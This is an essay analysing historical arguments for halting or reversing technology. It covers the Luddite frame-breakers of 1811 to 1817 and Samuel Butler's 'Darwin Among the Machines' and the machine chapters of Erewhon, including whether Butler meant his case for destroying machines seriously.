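# Arguments for halting or reversing technological development

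## What it means to halt or reverse a technology

Arguments for halting or reversing technological development hold that people should stop building some kind of machine, give up one they already use, or never invent it. Such arguments go back more than two centuries. English textile workers smashed machines with hammers in protest between 1811 and 1817. In 1863 Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published a letter calling for the destruction of every machine, and since 2023 several campaigns have asked governments to pause or ban the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Opponents tend to call all of these people "Luddites", although their proposals have little in common.

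A halt stops further development of a technology but keeps what already exists. For example, a government might license no new nuclear power stations but let the old ones run. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to end after a set time or once certain conditions hold. In a reversal, people give up or destroy technology already in use. Relinquishment, a term the American computer scientist Bill Joy brought to the debate in 2000, means choosing not to pursue a line of knowledge or technology judged too dangerous. A prohibition is a legal ban with no planned end, or one that lawmakers will lift only on strict conditions.

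Pauses, prohibitions and reversals overlap in practice. A pause is in effect a prohibition if nobody knows how to meet the conditions for ending it. A halt that also forbids replacements becomes a reversal as the existing machines wear out. It is therefore safer to ask what a proposal would stop, from what date, for how long, and by what means than to rely on its label.

A proposal to halt or reverse technology may target all machinery, a class of machines, or a single line of research. Only proposals that reach back to an earlier date ask people to give up things they already have and rely on. The halt may last for a fixed term, until certain conditions are met, or indefinitely. The means range from persuasion through national law and treaties to force. A scientist who asks colleagues not to run one experiment and a crowd that burns a mill both want to stop a technology, but they may disagree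 about everything else.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites are a good test case for these questions because their name now stands for hostility to technology in general, though their demands were much narrower. *Luddites and Luddism* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as artisans, mostly skilled textile workers, active in the English Midlands and North between March 1811 and April 1817. Their commander, "General Ludd", was fictional. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, traces the name to a Ned Lud who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Historians have found only traces of contact between the regions that used it. In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, the Luddites were framework knitters, or stockingers, who made hosiery. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, most were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand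 shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. Around Manchester, they came largely from the cotton trades, where employers were using steam-powered looms to lower weavers' wages.

The stockingers themselves worked at a machine. The stocking frame, a mechanical knitter, had been in use for some two hundred years, and most firms rented frames out to the knitters. The knitters objected to particular frames and particular employers. Wide frames made broad pieces of fabric that workers cut and sewed into cheap stockings, which soon lost their shape, whereas a properly made stocking came off the frame in one seamless piece. The knitters also complained of "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required, and of payment in goods instead of money.

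The framework knitters first disabled machines without breaking them. In February 1811, at the village of Arnold, they removed the jack-wires from a number of frames and left them in local churches as security for the good behaviour of the hosiers, the merchants who employed them. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March a crowd smashed about sixty frames. On 10 November another party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died in the shooting, but the rest got in and destroyed the furniture and all the wide frames. Griffin points out that they left the standard frames untouched.

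In a declaration of 1 January 1812, the knitters promised to destroy frames that made "spurious articles", along with any frame whose workman was not paid the agreed price in coin. The Marxists Internet Archive reprints the declaration in *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

The frame-breakers did not always follow this rule. Later attacks also hit standard frames worked at reduced wages or by women. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames at the house of George Ball, a knitter at Lenton. According to the reward notice, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, all five were working at the full price, and Ball's workmen certified that they had no complaint. An employer put up most of the reward, so the notice is hardly neutral. But a Nottingham magistrate who wrote to London that February also admitted he could find no motive for some of the attacks.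 He still thought resentment of underpaying hosiers was the "leading feature", and he added that some cloth a frame-breaker had taken at Clifton was returned the next day.

The knitters wanted to return to the terms of only a few years earlier. Their declaration cites prices regulated in 1809 and 1810, and a Luddite song quoted in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* includes a demand for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". For legal authority, they relied on the charter that Charles II had granted the Company of Framework Knitters in 1663, which gave the company powers to search workshops and police the quality of goods. The knitters claimed that it also entitled them to break offending frames, and they declared a later Act of Parliament against frame-breaking null and void. The croppers had a weaker legal case. Binfield finds only one statute that had protected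 them, a ban on the gig mill (a machine that raised the nap of the cloth for shearing), and Parliament had repealed it in 1809. Both groups wanted a reversal, but the knitters mainly wanted to reverse the terms on which people used machines.

Neither group named an end date. The knitters, however, were supposed to spare any hosier who paid the rate they wanted and made honest goods. When a public meeting in Nottingham on 26 March 1811 resolved to restore earlier piece rates, the attacks died away for some months, though not at once. In Yorkshire, by contrast, thirty or more men with blackened faces broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine at Linthwaite in March 1812. Their leader offered no terms on which the machines could stay, and he threatened to blow the place up if they found any machines working on a second visit.

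Textile workers turned to force after other means had failed. They had petitioned Parliament for years, and in 1808 it rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage. An Act of 1799 had made trade unions illegal. Knitters and hosiers negotiated in public in December 1811, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but reached no agreement. The machine-breakers also sent threatening letters, and in Yorkshire they raided for arms and murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

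The government answered frame-breaking with soldiers, spies, rewards for informers and heavier penalties. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, puts the force at 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808 to fight the French. Under the 1788 Act for the protection of stocking frames, a convicted frame-breaker faced seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act of 20 March 1812 made the penalty death. According to Hansard, a critic in the Commons debate of 20 February 1812 complained that ministers had given no reason for the change. The Act applied only to the hosiery and lace trades and was due to lapse in March 1814. It also required anyone who had another person's frame in the house to tell the owner of any damage within 24 hours and to go before a magistrate within 48. An Act of 1813 replaced death with transportation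 for life or for at least seven years, and an Act of 1817 restored the death penalty.

The 1812 Act had little to do with the best-known executions. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, but the Act did not cover the croppers' shearing frames, so those sentences must have rested on other charges. Repression helped end the movement, but so, according to Binfield, did some concessions on wages and the use of machines, a fall in food prices, and the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, the wartime trade restrictions that had cut British cloth off from foreign markets.

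### Wages, work and machines

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against a view still common around 1950, that machine-breaking was a blind and pointless reaction to misery. He distinguished two practices. In the first, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers damaged whatever would hurt an employer most in order to win concessions. The Wiltshire shearmen of 1802, for example, attacked mills but also burned hayricks, barns and kennels, which they had no objection to in themselves. Hobsbawm placed the Midlands Luddites in this category. In the second practice, workers attacked a new machine because it threatened their livelihood.

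He explains that knitters were scattered over dozens of villages and had no strike funds, so employers could usually find somebody to keep working during a strike. Breaking a frame stopped production whether or not everyone joined in. The town clerk of Nottingham made much the same point in 1814, when he said that firms that rented out frames had complete control over their workmen and that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce these firms.

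Hobsbawm found that even when workers targeted new machines, they were selective. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suited only to factories. Printers put up little resistance to the power press after 1815, and coalminers accepted blasting with explosives, because neither change left them worse off. In his account, workers were concerned with keeping their jobs and their customary standard of life, which included freedom and dignity.

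E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), explains Luddism in terms of law and custom. In the preface, he sets out to rescue the Luddite cropper, among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity", while allowing that such people's hostility to the new industrialism may have been backward-looking. In a passage that Griffin quotes, he describes Luddism as a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". Parliament was repealing old rules on apprenticeship and machinery and leaving wages and work to the market. On this reading, the machine-breakers were trying to keep their trade regulated.

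The bargaining account fits the stockingers better than the croppers. Hobsbawm overstated it even for the stockingers when he wrote that the Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery at all. Griffin describes the wide frames as new, and the men at Bulwell singled them out. Origins, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, states that the Luddites opposed shearing frames and mechanical looms because these threatened their crafts. The croppers wanted one machine gone because it did their job. None of this was a campaign against machinery in general. The nearest thing to one was the burning of two threshing machines in the West Riding in May 1812, which people at the time blamed on croppers without firm proof.

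### Satire, provocation and reductio ad absurdum

When the Luddites threatened in writing to break a frame, they meant it. Plenty of other writing about stopping machines is harder to take literally, because writers can argue for something they do not want, as they do in satire, provocation and reductio ad absurdum. The parliamentary fight over the 1812 bill contains an example of each.

Lord Byron's *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, published anonymously in the *Morning Chronicle* on 2 March 1812, satirises the bill's framers by adopting their position and making it ridiculous. Read literally, it recommends hanging weavers in clusters around every factory, on the ground that "Men are more easily made than machinery". Byron had defended the same workers in the House of Lords four days earlier, which shows that he meant the poem as satire. Readers in 1812 who did not know he had written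 it could judge this only from the tone.

Provocation puts forward an extreme position to force a response. It is the hardest of these forms to interpret because the author may reject the position, half believe it, or not have decided. In the Lords debate of 27 February 1812, as recorded in Hansard, Byron asked the peers whether they would put a gibbet in every field, place the county under martial law and lay waste everything around them. He opposed all of these measures and wanted ministers to explain how else their bill could work. Lord Holland, who spoke next, was astonished that none of them had replied.

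A reductio ad absurdum casts doubt on a premise or a way of reasoning by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Holland used one when ministers argued that frame-breakers were hard to catch and should therefore be hanged. He replied that fear of such a law had already made detection harder. Without the legal jargon, he said, the bill's reasoning was that because these offenders are difficult to detect, "we will render that detection still more difficult".

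An opponent can answer a reductio ad absurdum in two ways. One is to deny that the conclusion follows, as the Lord Chancellor did when he told the Lords to consider the death penalty together with the bill's new duty to report damage, which would make detection easier. The other is to accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. An author who tries to discredit a theory by showing that it would require destroying every machine may therefore find that some readers accept the reasoning and agree that the machines should be destroyed.

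## Samuel Butler's argument for destroying the machines

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a professor argues that machines will one day supplant mankind, and he persuades his nation to destroy most of its machinery. Butler had first made the argument nine years earlier, in a letter to a newspaper, and he rewrote it more than once in between. Its premises can be examined without settling how seriously he meant it. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls the novel a *jeu d'esprit*, a witty diversion, but still takes the argument seriously, since almost nothing in his analysis depends on what Butler expected of his readers.

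### The letter of 1863

Butler was a clergyman's son and a Cambridge graduate who sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep instead of entering the Church. He read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, he published an anonymous dialogue on Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the same paper carried his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius".

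Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats the lever as the common ancestor of all machinery and sets it beside the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines have developed from simple ancestors, and far faster than plants or animals.
2. People keep the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so human choice does for machines what natural selection does for living things.
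3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will be to machines what intellect has been to mankind.
4. More people every day spend their lives tending machines or improving them.
5. In time, therefore, machines will rule the world and humans will be the inferior race.
6. Anyone who wishes the human species well should therefore destroy every machine of every sort, at once.
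7. If someone objects that this is impossible, the impossibility proves that our servitude has already begun.

The early steps of Butler's argument are less fanciful than they sound. He observes that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct. In a footnote, he compares the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a useless organ in an animal, since it is what remains of a broad, flat foot that once kept the hot bowl off the table. In both examples, the objects change because people select among them, which doesn't require the objects to want anything.

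The argument has a gap between steps 5 and 6, because Butler gives no reason to mind being the inferior race. He describes the future machines admiringly, as creatures free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. He expects humans to be to the machines what horses and dogs are now to humans, and probably to be better off than in their present "wild state". The machines will treat people kindly because they will need people to feed them, mend them and help them breed. A reader who cared about human welfare might conclude from this that the machines should be left alone. To justify "war to the death", Butler needs a further premise, missing from the letter, that being inferior is bad however comfortable one is.

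Step 7 answers only one objection, that the plan is impracticable. If people can destroy their machines, Butler says they should, and if they cannot, he counts the failure in his favour. The forecast in step 5 does not depend on what people could have destroyed in 1863, and other evidence could count against it. For instance, machinery might stop improving, or people might go on improving it for centuries without losing control of it. The forecast is still hard to refute, because Butler calls the outcome "simply a question of time" and gives no date.

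It also does not follow that people who cannot destroy their machines are slaves to them. That conclusion assumes that whoever cannot do without a thing is its servant, and Butler's own letter contains a counterexample. He remarks that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible. The British therefore could not do without their cattle and sheep, yet Butler considers people the masters of those animals and models the future rule of the machines on that mastery. In the letter, people and machines depend on each other as people and livestock do, and this mutual dependence does not show which of them is in charge.

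"Impossible" is also vague here. People might lack the physical means to destroy their machines, be unable to act together, or be unwilling to accept the losses. A country that would starve without its railways may have no choice but to keep them. But if a country keeps its machines because it likes cheap coal, Butler would have to explain why it could not choose differently. When he adds that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", he treats their willingness to keep machines as proof that they cannot give them up. One could test the claim by looking for a people who gave up a large class of machines and lived tolerably afterwards, like the people Butler imagined in his novel.

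### The Book of the Machines

Butler returned to England in 1864. The next year he expanded the letter into "The Mechanical Creation" for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, and he expanded it again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator, a young colonist looking for new sheep country, crosses a mountain range and finds a handsome, courteous people whose technology is about that of twelfth-century Europe. A magistrate finds a watch on him, looks at it with hatred and marches him to a museum full of broken steam engines, clocks and railway carriages. The narrator later learns that the country once had better machinery than Victorian England, until a professor of "hypothetics", the main subject at its Colleges of Unreason, wrote a book against machines. Chapters 23 to 25 are the narrator's translation of that book, with gaps where he could not follow it.

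Stripped of its digressions, the professor's argument is this:

1. Machines have little consciousness now, but that gives no security that they never will.
2. The danger lies in the speed at which machines change, and not in any machine that exists.
3. Machines already reproduce, and people are part of their reproductive system.
4. People who neglect machines lose out to people who improve them, so the servant turns into the master by small steps.
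5. Unless people stop the development of machines, therefore, machines will surpass and rule them.
6. Mankind should not accept being superseded, even in comfort.
7. People would die without any machines, so they cannot destroy them all.
8. They should therefore halt all mechanical progress at once and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years.

To argue that machines could become conscious, the professor asks his readers to imagine someone looking at the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and he would have been wrong. The professor then points to plants that close on a fly but ignore a drop of rain, and to a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. He argues that if such behaviour involves a kind of consciousness, the more advanced machines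 have the germs of it too. If it does not, then conscious human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from existing ones.

Either way, the dilemma establishes only that conscious machines are possible. To argue from this possibility to destroying the machines, the professor shifts the burden of proof. Since nobody can rule the danger out, he asks, is it not "safer to nip the mischief in the bud"? Applied generally, this reasoning would forbid a great many things. Any reason to think the danger is likely has to come from his point about speed.

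Butler fears machines for "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and does not fear any that exist now. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and asks his readers to compare that span with the strides machines have made in the last thousand. He expects no matching advance in human bodies or minds. He then projects the trend forward by twenty thousand years, or a hundred thousand, but a trend of a few centuries is thin support for such a long forecast, and he adds little beyond the remark that there "seem no limits" to accumulated improvement.

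The point about speed also does not fit well with the remedy. If existing machines are harmless and only further change is dangerous, a halt ought to be enough, but the professor wants a reversal as well. He asks whether it is not necessary to destroy the more advanced machines already in use, "though it is admitted that they are in themselves harmless", and he gives no argument that it is. A defender could argue that every machine is the starting point for the next, and that people who live among steam engines will tinker with them whatever the law says. But that argument, which the professor does not make, is about how hard it is to enforce a halt.

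He spends more effort on reproduction, because some of his acquaintances had told him that machines could never come alive without it. He grants that two steam engines will never mate and produce young. But red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and he argues that the people who build machines are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

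His critics might answer that machines do not produce their own kind, since a thimble is made by a machine and not by another thimble. The professor replies that butterflies do not lay butterflies either, and that most ants and bees never breed. He adds that a complicated machine is "a city or society" rather than a single thing, and that each of its parts has its own special breeders. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as an early account of collective reproduction, in which a varied group of machines produces more machines although no single one can copy itself.

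The comparison describes how factories work accurately, but it supports the proposal less well. Unlike a bee, which does not know what it is doing for the clover and could not decide to stop, people can find out what they are doing for machines. The professor's book would be pointless unless they could also stop.

### How the servant becomes the master

The professor's strongest premise is about competition. Animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. A manufacturer who fails to replace a bad machine with a better one falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes this as the co-evolution of humans and machines, driven by market economics.

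This premise requires only rivalry between people, though the professor likes to write as if machines had designs on us ("they serve that they may rule"). Each rival acts sensibly in buying the better loom, and nobody has to choose the overall result. This may also explain why the professor expects the country as a whole to act. A manufacturer who alone gave up his machines would suffer for it, while other people went on improving theirs.

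As evidence that the change is well under way, the professor lists the stokers, colliers, pitmen, coal merchants, train crews and ships' crews who keep steam engines supplied, and he asks whether more people now tend machines than tend other people. The list proves less than he thinks, because people can tend something without being ruled by it, as Butler himself did during his years of looking after sheep.

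Butler's professor compares an engine driver with his engine, which must run when it has steam up. In practice the driver stops where other people have told him to or where something blocks the line, not whenever he likes, as we suppose. He obeys because they pay him in food and warmth, and the professor notes that the engine runs on food and warmth too. The driver has lost his freedom to an arrangement of employers, timetables and wages that exists to keep the engine running, rather than directly to the engine.

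Butler's letter called for destroying every machine, but the professor recognises that this would be suicide. He says that if people lost every knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics, they would be extinct within six weeks, and the few who lingered would end up worse than monkeys. Even a sudden loss of steam power would be like doubling the population with no extra food. He therefore asks people to destroy as many machines as they can do without. He expects "infinite suffering" from even this limited rebellion, but thinks a later one would be worse because dependence on machines grows every year.

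### The objections the professor answers

The most obvious objection is that machines exist only to serve human wants and disappear when they stop being useful, so they must always be our inferiors. The professor replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Machines do depend on being useful to people, but people now depend on machines for their lives, and a servant who can't be dismissed has a good deal of power. This is a better argument than step 7 of the letter because it concerns a growing dependence and does not treat all dependence as slavery. It still does not show that machines will end up controlling people.

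The professor answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own by arguing that people have none either. What a man does at any moment, he says, depends on his constitution and the forces acting on him, and we call his conduct free only because we do not know all of those forces. Two identical cowards facing identical terrors would run away in the same way, even a thousand years apart. The professor concludes that the lives of men and machines differ mostly in degree.

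This reply denies that people have free will rather than claiming that machines have it, but that is enough for the professor's purpose. If people rule the earth without free will, lacking it will not stop machines from doing the same. A reader might then ask why anyone should resist a future that is already fixed. The professor answers that nobody would plough or sow without believing that certain results follow from certain actions, and that people do their utmost only when they are sure the future will punish them for doing less. On this view, his book is itself one of the causes that influence what his readers do.

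He gives one sentence to a third objection, that man's moral influence will be enough to control the machines. He does not think it will ever be safe to put much trust in the moral sense of any machine.

The remaining group does not mind the prospect of machines becoming our masters. They say that the machines will treat us as we treat our domestic animals, that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that the change will not come for ten thousand years, or ten times that. They expect it to be so gradual that nobody's pride will suffer at any given moment. They also think that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that it would be foolish to refuse such benefits merely because somebody else gains more.

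In 1863 Butler himself had written that machines could reasonably be expected to treat humans kindly. In the novel, the professor's opponents make the same prediction and seem content with what the professor calls "so dishonourable a future".

### A refusal to be superseded

The professor could have given a good answer. His opponents promise happiness only "so long as" people remain profitable to the machines, and he has just spent several pages arguing that machines are acquiring stomachs and reproductive systems of their own. Once machines could feed, repair and breed themselves, people would be of no further use to them. The comparison with domestic animals would then look ominous, because farmers do not keep livestock for the animals' sake.

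He does not deny that people will be comfortable, or that the change is thousands of years away, but he writes, "With those who can argue in this way I have nothing in common." The thought that his race could ever be surpassed fills him with horror, and he believes that most of his compatriots will feel the same. Although he complains elsewhere of men who live in bondage to machines, his conclusion rests on this refusal to be surpassed, the premise missing from the letter, rather than on a forecast of misery.

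The professor's argument rests on his horror at the idea of machines surpassing humans, so evidence that machines would treat us well does not refute it. Nor does the distance of the danger, since he feels as strongly about his remotest descendants as about himself. But the argument works only on readers who share his feeling. It gives someone who would gladly be a well-fed dependant no reason to give up any machines, and the professor offers no other argument. He also does not explain how much suffering people should impose on the living to spare their distant descendants a comfortable inferiority. He says that they must choose between the two and assumes they will choose the suffering.

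He also defends the feeling by saying that he would be just as horrified to learn that even one of his ancestors, a million years ago, had not been human. He would lose all self-respect and take no further interest in life. Yet earlier in the book he assumed evolution, remarking that chance and change over many millions of years had moulded the human body into its present shape. His argument therefore implies the ancestry that he says he could not bear. Readers who accept their animal ancestry without despair may suspect that they could get used to being surpassed as well. Butler insisted that he was not mocking Darwin, but the contradiction seems deliberate.

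### Machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian makes a serious attempt to answer the professor. He argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, not a rival race, and that man is a "machinate mammal", one who equips himself with machines. When a man digs with a spade, the shaft is an extra bone in his forearm and the blade is a new kind of hand. His memory "goes in his pocket-book", and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

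Butler took this theory, in places almost word for word, from his article "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken piece of night-work"), which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865 and which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In it, he says it is a mistake to adopt the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", actually Butler himself, who had treated machines as living things and expected them to triumph over mankind.

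In the article's account, an ape learned to carry a stick, and over millions of years the habit helped its descendants to walk upright. They also learned to use the stick as a lever and a weapon. As they handled more things they noticed more, and their minds developed along with their hands. Butler argues that human societies keep changing because people keep acquiring tools, which he regards as new limbs, while the bee's civilisation hardly changes because she has practically no hands and has never added a tool to her body. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship," he writes. He claims that nobody can point to a race of people without any tools, and that such creatures would not be human.

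If this is right, the professor's argument fails at the fifth step, because machines cannot supersede mankind if they are part of it. Destroying three centuries of inventions would then be a kind of amputation. *Babbage Meets Darwin* compares the theory to the extended phenotype, the modern biological idea that the effects of an animal's genes extend beyond its body to things like a beaver's dam.

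Both Erewhonians believe that machines made man what he is and that people would perish without them. They disagree about whether a machine that runs itself still counts as a human limb. The professor admits that a spade or a plough has to "eat through man's stomach", since it moves only when a man or a horse supplies the strength. The steam engine alarms him because it burns its own fuel, oils itself, and controls its own speed with a governor. His opponent mostly talks about spades, umbrellas, false teeth and carriages. The limb theory suits these well, but the more a machine feeds and regulates itself, the less it resembles an arm. One can accept the theory for such simple objects and still wonder whether it applies to the machines that the professor expects in twenty thousand years.

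The limb theorist fears that machines, by making strong and weak people more nearly equal, will weaken competition until the human body degenerates and a man becomes "nothing but soul and mechanism". Because these mechanical limbs cost money, the rich have more of them, and he concludes that a millionaire is a more highly developed organism than a pauper. The Erewhonians get their custom of ranking people by horse-power from him, but they find the professor's argument about the machines more convincing.

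### The mangle and the civil war

The professor asked his country to destroy the inventions of the last three hundred years. He would have preferred five hundred but saw the need to compromise, and warned that anything less than three hundred would be insufficient. The Erewhonians agreed to destroy the inventions of the last 271 years.

The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after several years of arguing over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled it dangerous, and the limit was just long enough to include it in the ban. A cutoff date ought to prevent such disputes, because an official can apply it without judging each machine. But the professor's theory cannot supply the date, since he objects to the pace of change and never says when it became dangerous. The Erewhonians seem to have judged the mangle first and then chosen a date that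 would ban it.

The Erewhonians also banned all new inventions. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats an inventor as having typhus, one of the worst offences. By the narrator's time, nobody had broken this law for so long that the authorities could be lenient about his watch.

The revolution took place four or five hundred years before the narrator's visit (he gives both figures). It plunged the country into "the deepest misery", and a reaction against it very nearly succeeded. Machinists and anti-machinists then fought a civil war that lasted many years and, by Erewhonian accounts, halved the population. The professor had warned that giving up steam would be like doubling the population without increasing the food supply. By that comparison, the population would have had to halve before the survivors could eat as well as before. Butler leaves readers to work this out, and he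 does not say how many people died of hunger and how many in the fighting.

The anti-machinists won with the help of new machines. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, who teach at the Colleges of Unreason, insisted that their side use every known improvement in the art of war, and the Erewhonians invented several new weapons during the fighting. They also opposed carrying the new principles to their logical conclusion, and the narrator believes that without them the victors would have left no mechanical appliances in the country. The victors still wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

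The Erewhonians destroyed their machines, so by the test Butler had set in 1863 they were not yet slaves. The narrator still criticizes them as a people "quick to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic", and says they cut their own throats in the matter of machinery.

The destruction was incomplete. About two hundred years before the narrator arrived, when feelings had cooled, scholars began to search for fragments and for machines that people had hidden. They worked out what each one had been for and wrote many treatises on the subject. They studied the machines as an English antiquary might study flint arrowheads, with no thought of using them.

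## Whether Butler meant it

Six weeks after *Erewhon* came out, Butler told Charles Darwin that he had not meant the professor's argument seriously. In the letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he calls it an "obviously absurd theory" that machines are about to supplant the human race. He had first worked the idea out "for mere fun", thinking it would amuse others too. In the novel, he also wanted to show how easily a writer can defend an absurd proposition with "a little ingenuity and distortion", and his target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736).

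The letter is strong evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Butler wanted the good opinion of the man he was writing to, and some reviewers had read the chapters as an attack on that man. He also kept thinking about machines for years, and some of what he later wrote about them sounds serious.

### The letter and the two prefaces

Butler gave Darwin three reasons for hiding his target. The book already contained as much heresy as he dared include. Explaining the target would have made the argument less plausible, and he was relying on its plausibility to help the book find acceptance. Finally, he thought the chapters were funnier unexplained, and that people think harder about a puzzle, as advertisers knew when they asked the public "Where is Eliza?"

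Later that year he repeated the denial in print. In his *Preface to Second Edition*, he writes that few things would be more distasteful to him than an attempt to laugh at Darwin. He calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and is surprised that no reviewer has thought of the book that such an example would most naturally target. He refuses to name it but supposes that the hint will be enough.

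Butler wrote both statements after the reviews had appeared, and he had a motive for the denial. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, notes that Butler had sent Darwin a copy of the novel to win his favour. No reviewer had noticed the bishop, so the main evidence that the bishop was the target is Butler's own word.

Butler's later conduct supports his account, at least about Darwin. Between 1879 and 1887 he published three books against Darwin's version of evolution. In one, he accused Darwin of trying to create the impression that nobody had done major work on the subject before him. By then Butler had good reason to claim the machine chapters as his first attack on Darwin. He makes no such claim in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, though he traces the history of those chapters draft by draft. He does not mention the bishop there either.

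### Bishop Butler's method

The bishop wrote the *Analogy* against the deists, who believed God had created the universe but objected to special revelation and often attacked miracles. According to Historical Apologetics, a website about the defence of Christian belief, he replied that Christian revelation goes beyond what people can learn from nature but is analogous to the order of nature. If the deists found obscurities and apparent injustices in scripture, they could find the same in the natural world, which they already accepted as God's work.

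He defends life after death in a similar way. Every adult was once in the womb and then an infant, and both states were about as different from adult life as could be. Worms turn into flies, and birds break out of their shells. Another great change at death would therefore fit what nature already does, and nobody can show that death destroys the mind. The bishop does not call this a proof, but he argues that people have to act on probabilities and that even a low probability deserves attention when a great deal is at stake.

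The Erewhonian professor argues for machine consciousness with the same kind of reasoning the bishop used to recommend religion. Consciousness was once new, so he thinks that "some new phase of mind" may yet arise, and because nobody can rule it out, he wants people to break up their steam engines at once.

Most of the professor's detail also comes from analogy. Atmore explains that such arguments generally infer that if one thing resembles another in certain respects, it is likely to resemble it in others. The professor concludes that an eggshell and an egg-cup are both machines, since the shell holds the egg just as the cup holds the shell. He treats the whistles of passing locomotives as a kind of conversation, and likens the blood to a crowd of people going up and down city streets. These comparisons are neat, but they don't show whether a steam engine will ever think.

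Butler could have been parodying writers other than the bishop. Atmore points chiefly to William Paley, a theologian who argued that animal bodies are as complex as machines and must therefore have had a designer. Atmore also thinks Butler was mocking Darwin's comparison of natural selection with animal breeding, though he believes the novel is less critical of Darwin than most people suppose. The chapters would work as satire on any of these three men, so the text does not confirm that he had the bishop in mind, but it does fit Butler's claim that he was parodying a way of reasoning.

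### Hints inside the novel

The narrator has a low opinion of the professor's readers. Butler has him call the Erewhonians "easily led by the nose" when a philosopher has a reputation for special learning. A later professor, at the Colleges of Unreason, tells the narrator that the staff have a duty to make students think as they do, or at least as they find it expedient to say they do, so a book by a professor from such a place is poor evidence even of its author's beliefs.

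But Butler satirizes the narrator too. At the end of the novel, the narrator is raising money for a scheme to convert the Erewhonians to Christianity by selling their labour to Queensland sugar planters, and he remarks that they could be packed closely and fed cheaply. Readers cannot safely assume that Butler shares his contempt for the Erewhonians.

The professor's horror at being surpassed is better evidence, because he likens it to the horror of having non-human ancestors. Darwin had published *The Descent of Man* the year before *Erewhon*, and the second horror was a familiar reaction to it. Butler did not share that reaction, and in the letter he regretted that critics had represented him as disbelieving things "which I believe most firmly". So at the step on which the case for destroying machines depends, he gave the professor a feeling that he himself thought mistaken. He is unlikely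 to have done this if he wanted readers to agree with the professor.

Butler's own behaviour supports the same conclusion. Kerrigan records that he was aboard the first locomotive to run in New Zealand, in December 1863, six months after his letter against the machines. Kerrigan also finds no sign of hostility to machinery in the rest of Butler's work. There is no need to think that Butler wanted people to carry out the professor's programme, but it is harder to decide whether he believed any of the reasoning behind it.

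### An idea he kept returning to

Butler published the argument three times between 1863 and 1872. This is weak evidence that he meant it, because writers also rework jokes they like. In 1901 he was still fairly satisfied with the parts of the novel he had rewritten repeatedly, but he seems to have been judging the writing rather than the argument.

Butler gave a fuller explanation in 1880, which Kerrigan quotes at length. Darwin had traced living things back to one or a few original germs, and Butler wanted to know where the germs had come from. He wondered whether life might be just a very complicated mechanism. He observed that a kitten thinks a shoelace is alive because the tag jumps about, and that a grown cat will spring at a clockwork mouse. He then imagined a mouse so well made that it stopped and started, seemed to eat and drink, and cleaned its face with its paws. People might mistake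 it for a living animal, and if they could be wrong about the mouse, perhaps they were wrong about themselves, and a man was only a more versatile clockwork toy that ran for seventy years. In that case, machines could one day become complicated enough to count as alive.

Butler wrote of this period, "One must start with a hypothesis, no matter how much one distrusts it." Kerrigan concludes that the 1863 letter was a light-hearted thought experiment, not a satire. He argues more generally that critics have been too quick to treat Butler's irony, masks and elaborate analogies as signs of satirical intent. He accepts that the machine chapters of *Erewhon* were aimed at the bishop, but thinks Butler saw this use for his old material only when he was looking for things to put in the novel.

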